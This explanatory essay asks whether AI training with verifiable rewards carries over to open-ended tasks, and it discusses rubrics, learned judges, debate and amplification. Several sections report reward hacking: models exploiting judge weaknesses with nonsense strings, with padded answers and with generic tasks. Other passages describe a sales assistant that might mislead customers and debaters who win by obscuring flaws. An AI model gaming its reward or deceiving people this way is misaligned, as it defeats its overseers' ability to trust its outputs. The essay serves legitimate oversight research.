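*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a smaller but cleaner result. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program checking each one, and then tested it on GSM8K's school word problems. The base model already wrote its answers in the right form and scored 83 percent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 88 percent, averaged over four runs, while imitation alone gave 82 percent. Both tasks are mathematical, so this is transfer between similar tasks.

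In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model trained on games improved by 21.8 percent on algebra and 13.1 percent on a set of cognitive tasks, despite doing poorly on the games. The researchers attribute the gains to skill at satisfying constraints. But if the model barely learned the games, the improvement in algebra may have come from a more general effect of the training. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that RLVR on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.1 to as much as 24.1 percent but made it worse at coding.

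### From mathematics to conversation

Most of these studies don't test tasks that lack a verifier. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did in *Where and What to Reward?*, using a design that separates the training questions from the kind of reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. For some copies, a verifier assigned rewards by comparing the final answer with a known one. For the others, a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences, scored the whole reply without access to the correct answer.

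AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge, in this case another language model, prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from the web, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
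| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics alone made the model much better at conversation, so some benefit carries over to tasks with no verifier. But training on conversation helped far more. An existing model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions still scored only 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 percent on Arena-Hard, so more questions didn't close the gap. The untrained model scored 4.3 percent, which suggests it could hardly hold a conversation, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give a complete reply.

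Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model and found a gap at least as large. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores to every model it rated, but the conversation-trained model still scored higher than the verifier-trained ones. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 21.9 percent, against 8.9 percent for the mathematics-trained model.

More surprisingly, skill also transferred in the other direction. A model that trained on conversation and never saw a correct answer did almost as well on MATH500 as one trained on mathematics, and the two gained equally in coding. Better formatting can't explain all of the gain. Yin and colleagues found that wrong reasoning fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent of MATH500 answers, while correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer had made up only 1.8 percent to begin with.

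SPIRAL's game-trained version of the same model scored 78.2 percent on MATH500. Training on mathematics, on conversation, or on a mix of tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation led to scores of 78 to 80 percent, although the studies used different test conditions. The simplest explanation is that each kind of training brought out much the same ability, which the model had gained in pretraining, and that a small model needs only a little reinforcement learning to reach it. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 conversation prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and code.

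Mathematics training kept a small lead on the hardest problems, with 14.3 percent on three years of AIME papers against 11.7 percent for conversation training. It did not improve the model's GPQA score, which was 43.4 percent before and after. Training on web questions, mostly about science and mathematics, lowered that score to 38.9 percent. These GPQA results contradict the gain Yang and colleagues measured, and they come from a much stronger baseline.

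### Frontier models on open-ended work

The largest AI companies train far bigger models on many more kinds of task, so experiments on small models may understate how much skill transfers. Evidence from studies of frontier models on open-ended work is mixed.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Engineering has many automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, but agents have no such check on whether a line of research is promising. This result is consistent with skill from verifiable tasks transferring poorly.

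Persuasion looks like a task on which AI systems excel without a verifier, since no program can check whether an argument is good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. They remained less persuasive even after practising against the AI that beat them.

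Neither study shows what reinforcement learning contributed. Frontier models have been through pretraining, imitation, training on human preferences and RLVR, and their developers rarely disclose how much of each. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Pretraining could explain why the models have so much information to draw on, and language models generate text quickly however they are trained. Training on human preferences may also have taught them to write convincing replies.

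The research result is equally ambiguous. The agents may have failed because RLVR doesn't teach research judgement, or because the questions were too hard for any current system to answer in six days. The sample was also only two papers, and authors who have already answered a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), researchers would need to compare two versions of the same frontier model, one trained with RLVR and one without, on the same open-ended work. Yin and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they trained the models themselves, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

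## Tasks without a reliable verifier

Much professional work produces reports, briefs or plans, which no program can reliably grade. Some are much harder to judge than others, which affects how much a model could learn from them in a training loop like AlphaZero's.

### Degrees of verifiability

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei names five properties that make a task easy to verify. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the quality of the solution, and the checker can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

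| What someone has to judge | Time to a verdict | Cost of a verdict | Noise | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished game of Go | Under a second | Almost nothing | None | Complete |
| A program with unit tests (small automatic checks of what it does) | Seconds | Almost nothing once someone has written the tests | Some faulty programs pass | Complete on whether the program passes, lower on whether the tests are the right ones |
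| A legal brief | Hours for an expert to read it, months for a court to rule | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Large, since a good brief can lose | Partial |
| A government's ten-year education policy | Ten years or more | The cost of the whole policy | Very large, since much else changes in ten years | Low, since people disagree about its aims |

Even unit tests depend on human judgement. Keles argues that people use tests to state what they care about, and he doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

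In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that an AI system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. A country's ten-year policy meets none of these conditions.

Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Wei's example is a competition problem, which is trivial to mark with an answer key. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems like this from those anyone can check as given, such as a coding task that comes with tests. Unit tests can guide both training and search, but an answer key helps only in training, because a user's new question doesn't come with one.

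### The doubters' argument

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He means this as an optimistic claim, and expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Doubters use the same idea to argue that AlphaZero's recipe will not produce general reasoning:

1. Reinforcement learning works well only where rewards are frequent and accurate. Wei's explanation is that a network then makes many updates and each one carries a lot of signal.
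2. Much important work lacks such rewards. Karpathy's examples are creative and strategic tasks, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.
3. On these tasks, a model has to rely on imitating people or on skill carried over from elsewhere. Karpathy describes the second option as "fingers crossed".
4. A learned judge can't supply the missing reward, because training will find its mistakes and exploit them.
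5. More computing power will therefore widen the gap between tasks a program can check and tasks it can't.

Wei's law is not enough to support the argument, because it predicts that AI will solve verifiable tasks but leaves open what happens to the rest. Wei's main evidence is also selective. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but also that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few attempts at hard-to-verify tasks, successful or not.

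Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed self-play studies on language models and found them concentrated in verifiable domains. They take this as a sign that verifiability largely shapes progress. It could equally show that researchers prefer to work where they can measure results.

Commercial interest is another reason for uneven progress. In a post that Willison quoted in 2026, Karpathy said models had advanced so far in programming because of explicit rewards and business value. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, recounts a later version of Karpathy's view, in which everything can eventually be automated and verifiability mainly determines the order. His example of uneven ability is a model that writes excellent code but gives bad advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. That advice is easy to check, since the car has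 to come too, so a lack of verification doesn't explain this failure well. Developers may not have trained on such questions.

The second premise is hard to dispute, and the transfer experiments give the third some support. The argument depends most on the fourth, because a good enough learned judge would make the other difficulties much less serious.

### What an imperfect verifier teaches

Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 1 percent of the time. Its verifier passes every right answer and 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and pass, and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones pass too. The share of passed answers that are right is

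0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34 percent

Of a million answers, 10,000 right ones and 19,800 wrong ones pass the verifier, so about a third of the passing answers are right, the same share as with fewer answers. More search makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

The result depends heavily on how hard the question is. If 10 percent of the model's answers are right, 85 percent of the answers that the same verifier passes will be right. If only 0.1 percent of the model's answers are right, that falls to 5 percent. A verifier that works well on today's problems can therefore be nearly useless on harder ones. For 90 percent of passed answers to be right at the original difficulty, the verifier could pass only about one in 900 wrong answers.

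The effect of a verifier's errors over repeated training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose each round trains the model to reproduce the answers that passed, in the proportions in which they passed. A wrong answer that passed because of a random error will usually fail the next time, but a verifier with systematic errors will pass the same wrong answers every time.

| Round of training | Share right, random errors | Share right, systematic errors |
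|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 96% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |

If the verifier's errors are systematic, the model passes every check after one round and then learns nothing more, because all its answers score the same. Checking each answer twice would remove most random errors but no systematic ones.

Researchers disagree about whether verifier errors are usually tolerable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites work by Plesner and colleagues arguing that noisy verifiers may be tolerable, and work by Egashira and colleagues showing that systematic errors affect the outcome in ways an error rate doesn't predict. Both can be right, since the two claims concern different kinds of error. A language model used as a judge probably makes many systematic errors, because its mistakes come from a fixed set of parameters.

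A judge that gives graded scores can cause worse problems. Suppose it scores right answers 0.8 and the wrong answers that fool it 1.0, and each round multiplies an answer's share by its score. After ten more rounds, the share of right answers falls from 34 to 5 percent, while the average score rises from 0.93 to 0.99.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the reward a system trains on goes up while its performance on the real goal goes down. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured this by tracking acceptance (how often the verifier passed an answer) and correctness separately. In all three of the study's starting conditions, the model already produced some wrong answers that passed. In one condition, acceptance rose and correctness fell from the beginning. In another, correctness began to fall later, and in the third, both kept rising. So a flawed verifier doesn't always cause reward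 hacking, and the outcome depends partly on what the model can already do.

Karpathy described an extreme case in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Developers were training a model on mathematics, with a language model as the judge, when the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge happened to score as perfect. Developers can add such strings to the judge's training data as examples of bad answers, but Karpathy said the new judge would have other weaknesses, and he wasn't sure repeated repairs would be enough. He guessed that training against a language model might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

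*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports measurements from models trained on medical and scientific questions. A judge, either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A separate reference panel of judges scored the same answers.

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the panel rejected about 39 percent of the credit that the weaker judge newly awarded early in training. That share had risen by about 25 percentage points by the end, and models of three sizes showed the same pattern. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15 to 21 percent of new credit in medicine and 19 to 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The model trained with the weaker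 judge peaked after 200 steps, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

These results support Karpathy on weak judges and count against his guess about strong ones, at least for runs of this length. A panel of language models can miss the same errors as the judge, so the true error rates may be higher.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a system's outputs with both the verifier used in training and a panel of judges the system never trained against. This is a useful test in general, because a system that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier will pass the first check and fail the second, while real improvement shows up in both. The survey also warns that a verifier's original accuracy figures stop applying once training starts, because the system then produces outputs unlike those used to measure that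 accuracy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids the need for a panel by choosing a task with an exact answer. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of rules written as computer code. They built seven faulty verifiers, each with one part of the scoring broken, and also scored every answer with an exact verifier to see when the training reward diverged from the correct score. The method shows clearly how hacking starts, but the results cover only one task and one training recipe.

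### Rewards from real outcomes

For such tasks, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which depend on real outcomes, such as the result of a drug trial, that persuasive wording alone can't change. A system rewarded for correctly predicting a chemical reaction would have a verifier almost as hard to fool as the rules of Go.

The main difficulties are slow feedback and noise. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which someone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. Noam Brown of OpenAI told Latent Space that drug discovery may have the same problem, because it takes a long time to learn whether a drug extends life.

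When outcomes are noisy, as in lawsuits, it takes many trials to tell which of two strategies is better. Suppose one way of writing briefs wins 50 percent of cases and another wins 55 percent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), a law firm would need about 1,560 cases with each kind of brief to tell them apart. A court might take a year to decide each case, and an AlphaZero-style loop has to make thousands of such comparisons.

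Long tasks slow development even when they don't depend on an outside outcome. OpenAI's mathematics researchers say in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that evaluation becomes a bottleneck as models think for hours. Yu and colleagues write that designing a reward for scientific discovery that captures novelty or impact is an unsolved problem, partly because scientists may learn how to judge a result only after many experiments.

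An outcome can also be measured exactly and still be the wrong goal. A company that rewards a sales assistant for revenue can measure revenue accurately, but the assistant may mislead customers to increase it. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward using people's reports of satisfaction, which addresses this problem but reintroduces human judgement and its errors.

### Rubrics and learned judges

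Rubrics replace one vague question, whether an answer is good, with several narrower ones. For example, a rubric for a medical question might check whether the answer names the likely cause, mentions each of two warning signs, and recommends a test. A judge marks each of the four items yes or no, and an answer that satisfies three of them gets 0.75.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps a judge ignore superficial features, using 150 samples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead it. The rubric raised the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred the better answer from 36 percent, which is worse than chance, to 75 percent. GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose from 50 to 84 percent. Every model they tested improved, but even the best was wrong on about one in six of these deliberately hard cases. In training, such errors are likely to be systematic.

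Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, combined rubrics with self-play. Three copies of the same model take different roles:

1. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it, such as a long question, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
2. The judge, which never changes, also reads the article. It rejects tasks that are unclear or unrelated to the article, and writes a rubric for the rest.
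3. The solver sees only the task, searches for information over several turns and writes an answer.
4. The judge marks the answer against the rubric. The solver's reward rises with its score, while the challenger earns most when the solver's average score is one half, as in other self-play methods.

The judge has an advantage because it has the article, which the solver can't see. Neither role needs a better model or a human answer key. The scores below are averages over eight tests of open-ended work, including research reports, health advice and creative writing. For comparison, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models with the same judge on about 9,000 prompts that other researchers had collected.

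| Starting model | Untrained | Trained on collected prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

SCOPE improved each model by 5.4 to 10.4 points, about as much as the collected prompts did. It also improved answers to short factual questions, which the models hadn't trained on, by 7.8 to 13.8 points. On creative writing, SCOPE raised all three scores, while the collected prompts lowered two of them. This is the best evidence so far that self-play can work on tasks with no single right answer.

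Reward hacking appeared here too. When the judge didn't screen the tasks, the challenger wrote generic ones unrelated to the article. Without a penalty for length, the solver's answers kept getting longer, because the judge tended to favour long answers. Kwan and colleagues fixed both problems by hand, which works only for failures that a developer notices. They found that the judge was limited more by its ability to write good rubrics than by its ability to apply them.

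Each role trained for only 60 steps, so the experiment doesn't test what happens over the hundreds of steps that worried Karpathy. On WildBench, a test based on ordinary user requests, all three models reached their best score before the last round, though the drops were less than a point. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the tests. If it shares the training judge's preferences, some of the gain may come from matching those preferences rather than from giving better answers.

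### Learned checking of informal proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to verify than code but easier than essays. Experts usually agree eventually on whether a proof is right, but reading it takes time, and a program such as Lean can't check it until someone translates it into a formal language.

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek released in 2025, trains a language model to check proofs. This verifier lists the errors in a proof and gives the proof a mark. A second check tests whether the listed errors are real, since the verifier could otherwise justify a correct low mark with invented errors. DeepSeek then rewards a proof-writing model according to the verifier's marks and encourages it to find and fix problems before submitting a proof. As the writer improves, the developers use more computation to check its hardest proofs and train a better verifier on the results.

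The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Learned judges can therefore support strong reasoning in at least one field without an exact verifier. But mathematics is unusually favourable, because errors in a proof are objective and a careful reader can find them. Even so, checking research-level proofs is still unreliable. For example, experts rejected a proof that OpenAI had been confident about in its work on the First Proof problems.

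### Agreement among answers

Majority voting, which R-Zero relies on, is another substitute for a verifier. In an early example from *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), Google's Minerva model scored 33.6 percent on MATH with single answers and 50.3 percent when it gave the most common of many answers. The gains stopped before 100 samples, because voting finds the model's most likely answer and more votes only identify it more reliably.

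Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, try to correct popular mistakes with outside evidence. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and weights each group by

share of attempts × e^(η × evidence)

where the evidence score measures how well the search results support the answer, and η sets how much this counts. Suppose four of eight attempts give answer A, with an evidence score of 0.2, and four give B, with a score of 0.9. With η = 1, A gets 33 percent of the weight and B gets 67. The method then rewards each step of an attempt by how much it raises the model's probability of reaching its final group, with larger rewards for groups that have more weight. This gives the step-by-step signal that process reward models are meant to provide.

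On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method Hu and colleagues tested did better than other methods without a verifier and came close to the average score of a method trained on the true answers. However, all seven benchmarks have known answers, which let them measure the gain. Search results can also be wrong in the same way as the model, especially if the model chose what to search for.

### Debate

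Debate is a more literal form of self-play. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question. The copies take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train both copies by self-play.

Proponents of debate hope that a judge can recognise a flaw someone points out even if she could never have found it herself. If the fourteenth step of a 20-step argument is wrong, a debate can direct her to that step, so she doesn't have to understand all 20. Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of computational complexity. A judge with limited time can check answers that come with short proofs (the class NP). If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class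 believed to be much larger. One such question is who wins from a given position in Hex on a board of any size.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only a few pixels, which two debaters chose in turn while arguing for different digits. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

Later tests of debate used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, against 48 and 60 percent without debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering on such tasks but gave mixed results when the judge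 could see the same material as the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained the debaters by self-play and reported that this raised the judge's accuracy on reading questions by about four percentage points. Debaters in the reading tests could support their claims with quotations from the story, which makes these debates easier to judge than most real disputes.

A debater can also win with an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent can't find the flaw in time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a version of debate that prevents this in theory, under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are. If AI systems can out-persuade championship debaters, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, human judges may also reward skilful argument over truth. Debate gives some protection because both sides are equally skilful, but only if true claims are easier to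 defend than false ones.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a training method that resembles expert iteration but uses no external reward. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of a model and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies play the role of AlphaZero's search. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and in the next round its improved copies help the person with harder questions.

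To check a long contract, for example, a lawyer might ask five copies of a model about one section each, and each copy could split its section among five more. Three levels of splitting produce 125 small questions. If each answer is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all 125 are right only 28 percent of the time, so the process also needs a way to catch mistakes when it combines the answers.

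Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic tasks that are simple to break down. The models learned to solve them, but this doesn't show that people can split up questions of law or policy in a similar way. OpenAI tried a related approach on books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where a model summarised short sections and then summarised the summaries. The results matched the average quality of human summaries for only about 5 percent of books. Summarising a book in sections can miss a theme that no single section reveals, and splitting up some strategic judgements may cause the same problem.

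### Research agents without a strict verifier

Brown cites Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, against those who doubt that models can do well at tasks without a reliable verifier. The quality of reports is hard to verify, yet Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that the models did extremely well at writing them, and he called this an "existence proof". He thinks people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that models will improve wherever some measure of success exists, even a subjective one.

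Brown's position on open-ended tasks doesn't depend on self-play, which he expects to behave strangely outside two-player zero-sum games, so he could be right even if the AlphaZero analogy is wrong. Progress on reports could also come from skills learned on verifiable tasks, from human ratings or from learned judges, and the product's success doesn't show how much each contributed.

Users may also be unable to tell good reports from bad ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that close research into almost any keyboard, chair or water bottle its author owns would probably reveal flaws that make his life worse. He didn't notice them when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. Similarly, readers of a research report may notice clumsy writing or a missing citation but not that the report overlooked a relevant study. Training on their ratings would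 then improve what they notice and could make the rest worse.

The analogy has limits, because professional readers often check reports and suffer the consequences of errors, and their complaints later reach developers. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit both views. The research agents they tested did well at the engineering, where problems showed up quickly, but not at the research questions.

### Facts and tolerance for error

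Experiments could settle several of these disputes. Doubters and supporters make different predictions about whether a judge's errors remain stable over thousands of training steps, and whether judges improve as fast as the models they grade. The evidence on weak and strong judges suggests that a judge's quality matters a great deal, but nobody has published a comparable test over a very long run. Studies could also measure how often experts find serious errors in reports that users rated highly.

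Other disagreements are about how much error is acceptable, so Brown and his critics may agree on how often a report is wrong and still disagree on whether the system "works". Using the unchecked output of the 34 percent verifier makes sense if the benefit of a right answer is more than about twice the harm of a wrong one. An advertising agency that wants ideas for slogans might accept far worse odds, since a bad slogan takes only a few seconds to reject. A lawyer who submits a brief with an invented precedent could lose the case and face a penalty.

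Errors that are tolerable when people use a model may not be tolerable in its training reward. A person who catches one bad report loses an hour, while a systematic error in the reward affects every later version of the model. Someone can therefore be happy to use an imperfect research agent today and still doubt that training it on its users' approval would make it much better.
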